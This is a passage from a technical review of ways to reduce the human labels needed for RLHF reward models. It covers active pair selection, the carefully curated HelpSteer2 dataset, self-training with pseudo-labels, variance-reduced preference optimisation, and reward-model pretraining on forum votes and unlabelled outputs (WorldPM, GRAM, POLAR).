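Changing the exponent from 0.12 to 0.08 changes the win rate at 100,000 labels by less than one percentage point, but it changes the projected gain by a factor of 26. A win rate averaged over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about one point if the simulator's probabilities vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3. Measurements at many label counts would estimate the exponent more precisely than a single one, but the projection still extends the baseline's curve to 5,000 times the 200,000 labels available to train the baseline.

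The formula also assumes that both methods approach a 100% win rate given enough labels. If offline RLHF levelled off at 80%, no number of labels would let it match a method that exceeded 80%, and the gain would be infinite. The thousandfold figure therefore mostly reflects the ratio of two fitted exponents, whereas the tenfold figure was measured in simulation.

### Smaller gains, and none

Asghari and colleagues credit earlier work with gains of two to five times on a narrower range of prompts. Newer methods also claim savings. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and Zhang (2026) add a bonus that steers the policy towards kinds of answer with little preference data, and report better results than strong baselines. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares several rules for choosing pairs, and its two new rules produced strong training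 sets with fewer annotations.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, borrow from Swiss chess tournaments, which pair players with similar scores in each round. Their method, Swiss InfoGain, chooses pairs that maximise p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the first item wins, so it favours pairs that look evenly matched. After each round it updates the scores and drops pairs whose outcome is nearly certain. In a simulated ranking of 100 items with invented values, it used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Choosing pairs at random and fitting a Bradley-Terry model took more than 17,500 comparisons to overtake it, so Swiss InfoGain used about 86% fewer.

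This saving seems unlikely to carry over to language models. A hundred items form only 4,950 distinct pairs, so 17,500 random comparisons cover each pair three or four times on average. But a policy keeps producing new answers, so the reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared. The rule p(1 − p) also favors even splits, whatever their cause. That is harmless in a simulation where choices depend only on the items' values, but less so with people who miss things or disagree.

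Gleave and Irving tested similar rules on real human labels from Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons. Their algorithm repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one it rated most informative, until it had 4,096 labels. They tried favoring comparisons with the most even predicted split, favoring those with the highest variance across an ensemble, and Thompson sampling. None did significantly better than random selection.

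Gleave and Irving traced the failure partly to the ensemble. In a follow-up test with known label probabilities, the variance across reward models had a correlation of at most 0.36 with the actual error. They attribute this to the reward models all starting from the same pretrained model and staying too similar. The fixed random networks in DeepMind's heads address this problem, but those heads still share one underlying model, and Asghari and colleagues list deeper modelling of uncertainty as future work. Gleave and Irving add that their fixed pool of pairs may understate the benefit, since an algorithm that generates new answers could find more informative pairs.

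Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a more recent negative result in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They ran direct preference optimisation online with four models of up to 7 billion parameters and compared active with random selection under the same labelling budget. Active selection brought no consistent gain in win rate and made each cycle of selection and training about 20 times slower. They suggest that answers sampled from a well-pretrained policy are already varied and relevant enough for random pairs to train it well.

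Their experiment doesn't rule out selection by disagreement. The rule they tested picks prompts on which the policy's answers are most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. The policy already separates those pairs clearly, so the rule selects nearly the opposite of what DeepMind's does. The labels also came from other models, which makes a 20-fold slowdown look like a poor trade. Extra computing time matters much less when a specialist's label costs $50. Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. With one of the judges, its average score on standard benchmarks fell 9.55 percentage points when pairs were chosen at random, because some runs collapsed, but didn't fall with active selection.

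None of these studies compared selected pairs with random ones by having people judge both as training proceeded. Christiano and colleagues used real contractors in their main runs, but switched to computed labels when they compared selection rules. Gleave and Irving reused old labels, and DeepMind simulated its labels. A team could reasonably hope to need several times fewer labels by collecting them online and choosing pairs by disagreement, but the evidence doesn't justify planning on ten times fewer. Online collection has the stronger support, from both Christiano and colleagues' experiments and DeepMind's.

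### Small sets made with care

Developers can also collect fewer pairs and take more care over each one. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) contains only 10,681 prompts, with two answers each. Most prompts came from conversations shared by ChatGPT users. The researchers sorted the prompts into about 1,000 topics, sampled evenly across topics, and gave double weight to the most complex requests. The two answers to a prompt always came from different sources, mostly several generations of NVIDIA's own models.

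At least three people rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If their helpfulness ratings were far apart, two more people rated the answer. The vendor, Scale AI, supplied about 1,000 annotators. The first version, *HelpSteer* (2023), used about 200, with one person rating each answer. Those annotators first took a training course and a test on 35 samples.

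Annotators' agreement on helpfulness started at 0.465, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.706 after NVIDIA and the vendor clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and kept only the three closest of five ratings. Dropping the roughly 10% of samples that still had strong disagreement raised it to 0.791. Some of this increase is automatic, because keeping the closest ratings raises agreement even if nobody has become more accurate.

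The resulting reward models did well on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must give the better of two answers the higher score. Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2, compared with 73.9% after training on the much larger set of comparisons from Anthropic's early assistants. Besides more careful labelling, HelpSteer2 has answers from newer models and five ratings per answer instead of one choice per pair. The five ratings can't fully explain the higher score, because training on the first HelpSteer, which used the same five, gave only 66.1%.

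HelpSteer2 saved much less human work than its size suggests. It retained three sets of ratings for each of 21,362 answers, or about 64,000 sets. Wang and colleagues excluded roughly half of all annotations, so people must have produced about 128,000 sets, equivalent to judging 64,000 pairs of answers. That is about 40% of the 160,000 comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected for Anthropic, not counting the two or more human reviews that each annotation received. By the previous section's calculation, single judgements on different pairs provide more information than repeated judgements on one pair. But that calculation leaves out a benefit of repetition in HelpSteer2, where it exposed vague instructions and careless annotators.

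HelpSteer2's annotators weren't qualified to judge programming or languages other than English, so the researchers removed those prompts. Its successor, HelpSteer3-Preference, covers more tasks and languages, and Lambert lists it among the largest recently released human preference datasets. Other teams can use these datasets without hiring annotators, but the labels won't be on-policy for their models. HelpSteer2's extra raters and repeated review would also be difficult to use online, where DeepMind's algorithm needs 64 choices back before it can generate its next set of answers.

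## Extending a small labelled set with pseudo-labels

A developer that has paid for a few thousand human labels can generate many more pairs of outputs for only the cost of computing. The reward model can then predict which output in each new pair a person would prefer. If the developer treats some of these predictions as if people had made them, the training set grows without any further work from annotators. Such a prediction is called a pseudo-label. Unlike AI feedback, it comes from the same model that will learn from it. The usual procedure, self-training, has four steps:

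1. Train the reward model on the human labels.
2. Use it to predict the preferred output in each unlabelled pair.
3. Keep the pairs with confident predictions and record the predicted winner as the label.
4. Retrain on the human labels and the pseudo-labels together, then return to step 2.

### The confidence threshold

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score gap of 3 points means 95% confidence and a gap of 0.5 means 62%, so a 90% cut-off keeps the first pair and drops the second. In general, a cut-off c keeps pairs whose gap is at least log(c/(1 − c)), which is 1.4 points for 80%, 2.2 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%.

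The cut-off removes the least reliable guesses. It also makes retraining worthwhile, according to *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024). A model that learns from all of its own choices will keep making the same ones.

However, the pairs that pass are the ones the model already predicts with confidence. A label's pull on the score gap equals one minus the probability the model gave to that label. For the pair with a gap of 3, the pseudo-label's pull is only 0.05, and all of it comes from rounding 95% up to certainty. A pseudo-label of 95% would match the prediction and change nothing. A human label on the pair with a gap of 0.5 would have a pull of 0.38 if it agreed with the model and 0.62 if it didn't.

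The model's confident mistakes are worse. If people actually prefer the output that the model scores 3 points lower, a human label would pull the scores towards the right order with a strength of 0.95, while the pseudo-label pushes them slightly further apart in the wrong order. A reward model also tends to repeat its errors wherever the same feature appears, whereas careless human errors partly cancel out over many labels.

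### What unlabelled pairs can add

An unlabelled pair shows what the policy produces, but not which output people like. Suppose two reward functions fit all the human labels equally well, and only one of them values humour. If the policy would have written the same answers whichever function is right, then more of its answers can't settle the question. In symbols,

P(r | labels, unlabelled pairs) = P(r | labels)

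whenever the outputs are independent of the true reward function r. Pseudo-labels don't get around this, because the reward model computes them from labels and outputs that the developer already has.

Unlabelled data can help identify people's preferences only if something connects the outputs to those preferences. If people selected the unlabelled answers as good examples, the selection itself is evidence of what they value. The developer can also assume that features which occur together deserve similar scores. Suppose the reward model has learned from human labels to give higher scores to answers that cite a source, and those answers also tend to get their dates right. Self-training on the pairs where the model is confident then leads it to give accurate dates some weight, which helps with pairs where neither answer cites anything. But if answers with sources also tend to be long, the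 model learns to give longer answers higher scores in the same way.

### SURF and simulated robots

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) applied self-training to simulated robots. An agent's past behaviour supplies unlimited unlabelled pairs of clips, and SURF sampled ten of these for every labelled pair. It built on PEBBLE, an earlier method in which the agent explores before receiving any feedback. SURF also used active learning, which works well with pseudo-labelling because the two use different clips. Active learning selected clips for labelling where an ensemble of three reward models disagreed, while pseudo-labels went to clips with confident predictions.

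SURF's other addition was temporal cropping, which cuts both clips in a pair to a random shorter length and keeps the original label. This assumes that a judge who prefers one clip would also prefer a slightly shifted or shortened version of it. This assumption is plausible for steady walking, but less so if the robot falls over in the last half-second and the crop removes the fall.

On a task where a robot arm opens a window, SURF with 400 labels performed as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. PEBBLE needed 2,500 labels in its own paper, about six times as many. With equal numbers of labels, SURF beat PEBBLE on all six robot-arm tasks and matched training on the true reward in four of them. It also beat PEBBLE on three locomotion tasks with 100 or 1,000 labels. On a walking task, Park and colleagues found that pseudo-labels and cropping each helped, and that using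 both worked best. SURF's advantage over PEBBLE was largest with only 50 or 100 labels.

SURF's confidence threshold was 99% on some tasks and 99.9% on others, and lowering it to 95% on the walking task hurt performance. The labels in these experiments came from a program that compared the clips' true rewards and never made a mistake. Christiano and colleagues, however, assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, so 5% of choices are wrong even in obvious cases. A reward model that accurately predicted such a person's choices would never be more than 95% confident, so SURF's thresholds would reject every pair. A lower threshold would accept some pairs, but more of their pseudo-labels would be wrong.

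### Self-training on language models

He et al. applied the method to language models and called it Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling (SSRM). They combined eight public datasets, totalling about 700,000 labelled pairs, and hid most of the labels. Some of the datasets, including UltraFeedback, contain labels from GPT-4, so the experiment tests how far a set of labels can be extended but doesn't isolate human labels. The confidence cut-off was 80%, and training restarted from the original language model in each of three rounds to avoid overfitting.

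| Model | Labels used | RewardBench score from those labels alone | Score after self-training | Score with all 700,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 175,000 | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43,750 | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |

Self-training closed 76% of the gap to full supervision for Gemma and 88% for Llama. Llama started from a sixteenth of the labels, but the saving was closer to fourfold, because self-training from 43,750 labels scored about the same as ordinary training on 175,000, which reached 83.7%. The other 525,000 labels added only 2.5 points, so almost any method that matched ordinary training on 175,000 would have come close to full supervision. He and colleagues started Llama from the smaller set because they expected little improvement from the larger one.

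In the third round, Llama trained on about 308,000 pseudo-labels, seven for every label from a human or GPT-4. Together they were equivalent to roughly 131,000 ordinary labels. The cut-off still rejected 53% of the unlabelled pairs.

Self-training didn't always correct a model's errors. In RewardBench's Chat Hard category, He and colleagues report that the right answer tends to be the simpler one. Gemma scored 50% there before any training, 36.0% after training on 175,000 labels and 35.7% after self-training. Training on the labels had made it choose the wrong answer more often than chance, and self-training didn't fix this. Training on all the labels raised the score only to 37.5%. Llama's score rose from 40.8% to 59.2% with self-training, so a larger model can sometimes correct a mistake this way. He and colleagues attribute the difference to Gemma's limited capacity.

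Other results were erratic. Gemma's reasoning score fell from 51.6% to 41.4% in the first round of self-training, then rose to 68.1% in the second. When scores vary this much, differences of a few points aren't reliable without repeated runs.

He et al. also tested whether the better reward model produced a better policy. They labelled the same data with Gemma reward models from before and after self-training, then trained a policy on each set of labels with DPO. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of 10, the untrained model scored 1.41, the policy trained on the earlier reward model's labels scored 1.76, and the policy trained on the later one's labels scored 2.29. The improvement carried over to the policy, though all three models were very weak.

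### What later work changed

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, reran SSRM with far fewer labels. They used 1% of UltraFeedback (611 pairs) or 10% (6,113), and GPT-4 Turbo judged the trained policies, with a correction for its preference for long answers. SSRM's results depended on the model:

| Policy and number of labels | DPO, labels only | SSRM | Lee and colleagues' method |
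|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 611 | 17.0% | 14.9% | 26.7% |
| Mistral 7B, 6,113 | 18.0% | 16.2% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, 611 | 12.1% | 14.9% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, 6,113 | 13.0% | 15.1% | 20.7% |

On Mistral, SSRM did worse than training on the labels alone. Researchers may not tune a rival's method as well as their own, but the result fits a limitation that He and colleagues acknowledge: an initial reward model trained on too few labels may assign poor pseudo-labels and spread its errors.

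Lee and colleagues' own method labels single answers instead of pairs. It estimates how the scores of winning and losing answers are distributed and sets a threshold between the two distributions. Unlabelled answers that score above the threshold are treated as winners, and those below as losers. Training starts with almost all the weight on the real labels and gradually shifts it towards the pseudo-labels. Because it doesn't need pairs, the method can use ordinary question-and-answer data, in this case 20,786 answers from the UltraChat dataset.

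Those answers were originally meant for supervised fine-tuning, so they are probably better than a random sample of model outputs, and part of the gain may come from imitating them. In one example, the policy answers a question about sewing on a button with a list of materials and numbered steps, much like an UltraChat answer on the same subject. Imitating good answers is still a useful way to save labels, but someone has to produce those answers first.

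Their evidence that the method withstands noisy labels is weaker. In a toy task where the shorter of two words counts as better, they reversed half of the labels, which left no net information about which word was better. The method still scored 75.7% with ten labelled pairs, but only 56.3% with 100. The higher score must come from something other than the labels, such as chance, the unlabelled words or a tendency the model already had.

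Labelling single answers also creates a problem that pairs avoid. Bradley-Terry training constrains the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, but not their overall level. In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) give the example of a reward model that scores two answers to one prompt at 101 and 100, and two answers to another at 1 and 0. It ranks both pairs correctly, but any single threshold between 1 and 100 would label both answers to the first prompt as winners and both answers to the second as losers. They add a penalty during training that pushes the average score of each labelled pair towards zero. With perfect centring, both pairs would score 0.5 and −0.5.

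Xu and colleagues trained reward models for individual users who had each given only a few dozen to 150 labels. Adding pseudo-labels without the penalty reduced accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 percentage points for users in the training set, while adding them with the penalty raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points. The larger gains, 1.3 and 1.8 points, came from real people's choices between Reddit summaries. These gains are much smaller than SSRM's, probably in part because the models started from the internal representations of an existing reward model and had less left to learn.

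They also varied which models wrote the unlabelled answers, in an experiment that used simulated users and deliberately reversed 20% of the labels. When the same six language models wrote the labelled and unlabelled answers, pseudo-labels added 3.21 points. When two other models wrote all the unlabelled answers, the gain fell to 0.66 points. Pseudo-labels may therefore lose value as the policy changes, as human labels do, although this experiment didn't train a policy.

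### Mistakes that reinforce themselves

Recent methods still treat error propagation as a central problem. *GRAM-R²* (2025), which trains a reward model to give reasons for its choices, discards pseudo-labels below a confidence threshold, much as SSRM does. *ConsistRM* (2026) records the pseudo-labels from earlier rounds and looks for agreement over time. This should reduce the influence of unstable guesses, but it is less likely to catch a mistake that the model has repeated since the first round.

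The danger is easier to see in mathematics, where researchers can check pseudo-labels against the right answers. A common method has a model attempt each problem many times, takes the most frequent answer as the pseudo-label, and rewards the attempts that match it. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on difficult competition problems where almost all of its pseudo-labels were wrong. During training, its attempts at each problem converged until nearly all gave the same answer, and its accuracy fell to zero. On easier problems with another model, taking 64 attempts instead of 16 made training steadier, but extra attempts only reduce the randomness of the vote, so they can't help when the model's most common answer is wrong.

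The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that filters reduce this bias but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers. Wrong pseudo-labels don't always ruin training, however. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes it as unsettled when label-free training works, and examines whether the errors across a batch have a common component. Errors that push the model in unrelated directions can largely cancel, whereas a shared bias, such as a preference for length, adds up.

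*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies wrong pseudo-labels as the main cause of collapse when training on tasks with checkable answers. Its method obtains true labels for a limited number of problems, choosing those where a true label would change the learning signal most. This prevented collapse when other selection methods did not. Training on the selected true labels alone, without any pseudo-labels, also produced strong gains, so choosing the right problems to label accounts for much of the benefit.

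For preferences, this suggests having people check a random sample of the confident pairs, which could reveal a mistake that every reward model in the ensemble shares. Selecting pairs by disagreement would miss such a mistake. If people judge 200 pairs that the model predicts with 95% confidence, they should contradict it about 10 times. Twenty contradictions would be more than three standard deviations above that, which would be a good reason to stop self-training.

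### Using a known reference policy

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use unlabelled answers in a way that can cancel the labelling model's errors. Developers often know exactly which model wrote the answers that people compared, and they can use this reference policy to generate any number of further answers to the same prompts.

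The method, variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), first trains an auxiliary model on the human labels to predict preferences. It then trains the main model, which can be a reward model or a DPO policy, on a corrected loss:

corrected loss = loss on human labels − predicted loss on the same pairs + predicted loss on new pairs

The predicted loss is the expected loss if the auxiliary model's probabilities are right. It uses no threshold, so both hard and easy pairs count.

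A simpler calculation shows why this works. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two answers. In 100 labelled pairs, they chose it 60% of the time. The auxiliary model predicts 58% for those pairs but 52% for 100,000 new ones, which suggests that the labelled sample happened to favour long answers. The corrected estimate is 60 − 58 + 52 = 54%. If all its predictions were 10 points higher, the estimate would still be 60 − 68 + 62 = 54%. The predictions for the new pairs alone would have given 52% in the first case and 62% in the second.

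The cancellation requires the new answers to come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. The correction also needs a reasonably accurate auxiliary model to reduce random error, since a poor one can add more noise than it removes. Ye and colleagues prove that, with enough labels and a good auxiliary model, VRPO's estimates vary no more than those of ordinary training. They also identify two cases where the main benefit disappears:

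- The reference policy always gives the same answer to a prompt. New samples then only repeat the labelled answers.
- The main model can represent people's preferences exactly. The same settings are then right for every pair, so it doesn't matter which answers happened to be in the labelled sample. The remaining uncertainty comes from noise in people's choices, which unlabelled answers can't reduce.

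If the main model is too simple to fit every kind of pair well, by contrast, its best fit is a compromise between them. The right compromise depends on how common each kind is, which unlabelled answers show. Real reward models are probably always too simple to some degree, so unlabelled answers should usually help.

In tests on the comparisons from Anthropic's early assistants, a GPT model rated VRPO's answers above those of standard DPO about 80% of the time. Against the strongest alternative, a version of DPO designed for noisy labels, VRPO won 53% to 64% of the time. Its advantage was smaller on Reddit summaries, where the available reference policy was only similar to the one that had written the labelled summaries. The researchers did not estimate how many human labels the method would save, and no people judged the results.

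VRPO needs a known reference policy, which also limits the labels it can use. The method suits a single batch of comparisons between answers from one fixed model. The labels for Llama 2 came from successive versions of the policy, and HelpSteer2 paired answers from different sources by design. A developer using either dataset would have to reproduce its mix of sources for the correction to cancel properly.

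## Learning from unlabelled data before using human labels

Self-training starts with human labels and extends them to unlabelled data. A developer can also reverse the order, training the model on unlabelled data first and then using a few human labels to pick out what people want from what it has learned. For a language model, ordinary pretraining already provides the first step. Some methods add another stage of training on unlabelled data, either for the agent whose behaviour people compare or for the reward model that learns from their choices.

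Unlabelled data has the same limit as pseudo-labels, because outputs that don't depend on people's preferences can't provide information about those preferences. But it can make each human label more useful. An agent that has already practised can produce behaviours worth comparing, and a reward model that already represents the differences between outputs can apply what it learns from one label to many similar pairs.

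### Exploring before the first question

At the start of training, a simulated robot moves at random. Clips of random movement are hard to judge, and a choice between two of them says little about how the robot should walk. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, therefore had the agent explore for 10,000 time steps before anyone compared its behaviour. During this stage it earned a reward for novelty:

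novelty reward = log(distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour)

A state describes the robot's situation at one moment, such as its position and speed, and its neighbours are states the agent has already visited. A state ten times as far from its neighbours as another earns 2.3 more reward. The sum of these rewards over all visited states estimates how widely the agent's experience is spread, so maximising it pushes the agent towards new situations. Exploration gives people varied and more coherent clips to choose between, but it doesn't show which movements they want.

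PEBBLE then learns from comparisons much as Christiano and colleagues' agents did. Those earlier agents used reinforcement-learning algorithms that learned only from the latest behaviour and then discarded it. Such algorithms work well with a reward model that keeps changing, but they need a great deal of experience. PEBBLE stores all past experience and rescores it whenever the reward model changes, so the agent can keep learning from old behaviour without relying on outdated scores. This saves labels because people give them in batches during training, and an agent that learns more from each step needs fewer batches. On two of the walking and running tasks, for instance, 1,400 labels came in ten batches of 140, one every 20,000 steps.

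With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE did as well on three locomotion tasks as the same algorithm trained on the true reward. A reimplementation of Christiano and colleagues' method with 2,100 labels did worse than its own underlying algorithm trained on the true reward. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward in six robot-arm tasks, but these took between 2,500 and 50,000 labels each. At four seconds per comparison, the middle of the range for Christiano and colleagues' contractors, 1,400 labels take about an hour and a half and 50,000 take about 56 hours.

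Lee and colleagues tested the parts separately on a four-legged walking task. Rescoring improved performance considerably, and exploration improved it further. Adding exploration to the older method also helped on two of the three locomotion tasks. Requesting labels for the pairs with the most uncertain reward predictions worked better than choosing pairs at random on the four-legged robot, but made no difference on the two simpler robots.

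A program that never made mistakes supplied the labels in all these experiments. The researchers also supplied labels themselves, spending up to an hour per behaviour, and taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues had used 900 for a similar backflip. The difference isn't a controlled result, since the training algorithms also differed and nobody scored the backflips, but it shows how little human input an agent can need once it has practised. A two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's own reward had earned top scores by hopping on one leg, and the researchers taught it to walk on both with 200 comparisons.

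A language model needs less of this kind of exploration, because pretraining has taught it many coherent ways to answer a prompt. Developers have instead looked for ways to give the reward model more training before training it on human labels.

### Preferences found in public data

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes work at Anthropic on such a stage, called preference-model pretraining. The reward model first learns to predict judgements that people have already made in public, such as votes on forum answers, and then learns from comparisons that the developer has paid for.

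Public votes and edits differ from unlabelled text because they record preferences, such as when a reader votes for an answer or an editor replaces one sentence with another. Developers can use them to learn what people value. They cost the developer little because people produced them for their own reasons, but the developer has no control over who voted or why. An early answer also has more time to collect votes than a better one posted a week later.

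The largest published test is *WorldPM*, by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models. According to the paper, Askell and colleagues had found that pretraining made small sets of human labels more useful, but had only tried it with 5,000 human comparisons and tested on data like the training data. The WorldPM team collected 15 million pairs of answers from the StackExchange question-and-answer sites, more than ten times the number of human labels used for Llama 2. They treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one, and trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs.

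They chose StackExchange after training the same model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. It scored 84.4% on RewardBench with StackExchange data, 77.0% with Reddit and 69.0% with Quora. Pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3%, so most of what the model learned from votes on mathematics carried over to other subjects.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on three ordinary preference datasets, with and without the StackExchange stage, to measure its effect on later training. The table gives the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy, corrected for answer length and formatting. The middle columns show averages over five tests in which one answer is objectively correct, and the last two columns are based on people's choices in Chatbot Arena.

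| Labels used for fine-tuning | Objective tests, without votes | Objective tests, with votes | Human choices, without votes | Human choices, with votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 7,000 (HelpSteer2) | 65.5% | 70.8% | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| About 100,000 (UltraFeedback) | 68.0% | 71.6% | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| About 800,000 (RLHFlow) | 73.5% | 74.8% | 68.1% | 68.9% |

Pretraining on StackExchange votes helped most when labels were few. With it, 7,000 HelpSteer2 labels gave better results than 100,000 UltraFeedback labels did without it. This doesn't mean that votes replaced 93,000 human labels, because UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4 and NVIDIA's annotators put far more work into each HelpSteer2 comparison. Comparing results within a row is fairer, because only the pretraining on votes differs.

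The gains are also smaller on human choices than on tests with a right answer. During pretraining, the models kept getting better at spotting deliberate flaws as they saw more votes, and the largest ones also kept improving on objective questions. More votes did not steadily improve accuracy on human and AI judgements of general quality. Wang and colleagues suspect a conflict over style, since the models came to rely less on length while some judges favoured long answers. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs where the longer answer had won the vote, but only 57% of pairs where the shorter answer had won. Most of the later improvement was on the second group.

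When the team used the resulting reward model to train a policy, the policy's scores on five internal benchmarks rose by 1.1 points for open questions, 2.3 for mathematics, and 4.6 to 7.9 for creative writing, instruction following and code.

Conversations with chatbots are another source of found signals. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on the feedback users give in real conversations, without any annotated pairs, and reports results comparable to or better than those of conventional reward models. A chatbot provider can collect this feedback on its current model, so the data could stay closer to on-policy than old forum votes.

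### GRAM

Forum votes are still human judgements, but in *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) tried to prepare a reward model with answers that nobody had judged. Their reward model is generative, meaning it keeps a language model's ability to write text. It reads a prompt with two answers and predicts the next token, "A" or "B", instead of giving one answer a score. To score a new answer, it compares that answer with a reference answer in both orders and averages the probabilities that the new one wins, which reduces any bias towards the first or second position.

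In the first stage, the model reads a prompt x and learns to write two answers to it, one after the other. The loss for answers y₁ and y₂ is

loss = −log π(y₁ | x) − log π(y₂ | x, y₁)

The model learns from the first term what answers to this prompt look like, and from the second how another answer tends to relate to the first answer. Removing the second term lowered the RewardBench score by 1.9 percentage points. Wang and colleagues argue that the model learns to recognise the features that make one answer better than another. But the loss doesn't mark either answer as the better one, so the model has to get that information from labels or earlier training.

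The second stage supplies the labels. The model learns to predict "A" or "B" from recorded preferences, with a technique called label smoothing. Instead of aiming for certainty, it aims to give the preferred answer a probability of 1 − ε, with ε set to 0.1. If d is the gap between the model's internal scores for the preferred and rejected answers, the loss is

loss = log(1 + exp(−d)) + εd

The first part is the Bradley-Terry loss, which shrinks as the gap widens, and the second part penalises wide gaps. Their sum is smallest at d = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1 and corresponds to 90% confidence. Smoothing therefore treats each label as if it had a 10% chance of being wrong, and it stops the model from widening the gap indefinitely on labels it already fits. In a version with 3 billion parameters, removing smoothing lowered the RewardBench score from 83.6% to 82.1%.

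The results for the version with 8 billion parameters show how much each change contributed:

| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs like the training data | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Scores single answers | 69.3% | 74.1% |
| Predicts "A" or "B" | 66.8% | 80.0% |
| Predicts "A" or "B", with standard label smoothing | 67.9% | 80.7% |
| GRAM, with both stages | 70.4% | 85.1% |

GRAM beat the conventional reward model by 11 points on RewardBench, but more than half of that gain came from predicting which of two answers is better, "A" or "B", instead of scoring single answers. Removing the unlabelled stage lowered GRAM's score by 3.9 points. Using GRAM as the reward model in reinforcement learning also produced a better policy. With GPT-4 as the judge, that policy's answers beat GPT-4's own 12.6% of the time, compared with 8.8% when using the best reward model trained on labels alone and 4.6%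 for the policy before reinforcement learning.

These experiments used a subset of 400,000 preference pairs, with the labels hidden in the first stage, so they don't show what happens when labels are scarce. To test that, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the finished model on comparisons of summaries. With 3,000 comparisons it reached 75.6% accuracy, while a reward model trained on all 92,000 reached 77.8%. This suggests the method could reduce the labels needed for this task by up to thirtyfold, with accuracy 2.2 points lower. But the finished model had already learned from a general dataset of preference labels that included summaries, so much of the reduction could come from labels collected earlier for other purposes.

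A separate test comes closer to isolating the unlabelled data. Each model learned from 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries, and three of them first trained on 100,000 unlabelled pairs:

| Unlabelled pairs in the first stage | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| General, with summaries removed | 67.4% |
| General, including some summaries | 71.6% |
| Summaries only | 74.7% |

Training the first stage on answers to other kinds of prompt raised accuracy by 10.9 points, so what it learns transfers to a new task, though outputs from that task work better. However, the baseline was suspiciously weak, barely better than guessing after 5,000 labels, and a stronger baseline would probably have left less room for improvement.

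The result is useful in practice even if the true gain is smaller. When the policy changes, a developer can generate new outputs from it and repeat the first stage without hiring anyone. GRAM took its unlabelled answers from a fixed dataset, so it did not test whether this would keep a reward model accurate with fewer new labels.

### POLAR

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, used unlabelled text on a much larger scale. Their method, policy discriminative learning (POLAR), trains a reward model to recognise whether two outputs came from the same language model. A computer can create the training examples without human judgement:

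1. Take the opening of a text and choose two language models at random from a pool of 184.
2. Have the first model write two continuations, A₁ and A₂, and the second model write one, B.
3. Train the reward model to score A₂ above B when A₁ is the reference, using the Bradley-Terry loss.

The idea comes from the same equation as direct preference optimisation, in which a reward function describes the difference between the starting policy and the best one. If a reward model can measure how similar two policies are, a developer can choose a target policy and reward outputs for resembling it. People have to supply the target, because similarity to an arbitrary policy doesn't reflect human preferences. In the second stage, they rank three answers to a prompt. The best answer becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst.

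The researchers generated 3.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) for the first stage, about 120 times as much text as WorldPM used. They then trained reward models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one predicted human preferences on science and technology questions with 81.0% accuracy, compared with 54.8% for the best existing model they tested.

Very little of that 26-point lead is evidence for pretraining. In this test, POLAR is given the best answer and has to choose between the second and third. The existing models also had the best answer in their prompt, but nobody had trained them to use it. When Dou and colleagues skipped the unlabelled stage and trained only on human rankings, their models were still competitive on the same kind of test.

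The unlabelled stage mattered more when the reward models trained a policy. The table gives the policy's average score on 20 benchmarks, for a policy that scored 56.49 before reinforcement learning:

| Reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, trained on the same human rankings | 57.60 | 59.73 |
| With reference answers added | 59.45 | 60.76 |
| With reference answers and unlabelled pretraining | 62.60 | 63.18 |

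Pretraining added 3.15 points with the small reward model and 2.42 with the large one, more than the reference answers did. Supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers left the policy's average at 56.44, so the improvement didn't come simply from having good answers to copy.

POLAR needs a reference answer for every prompt used in reinforcement learning, whereas a conventional reward model can score an output without one. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that collecting references adds to annotation costs. A strong language model can write them instead, but the policy then learns to resemble that model. Early experiments suggest that one reference might serve several prompts that call for similar reasoning.

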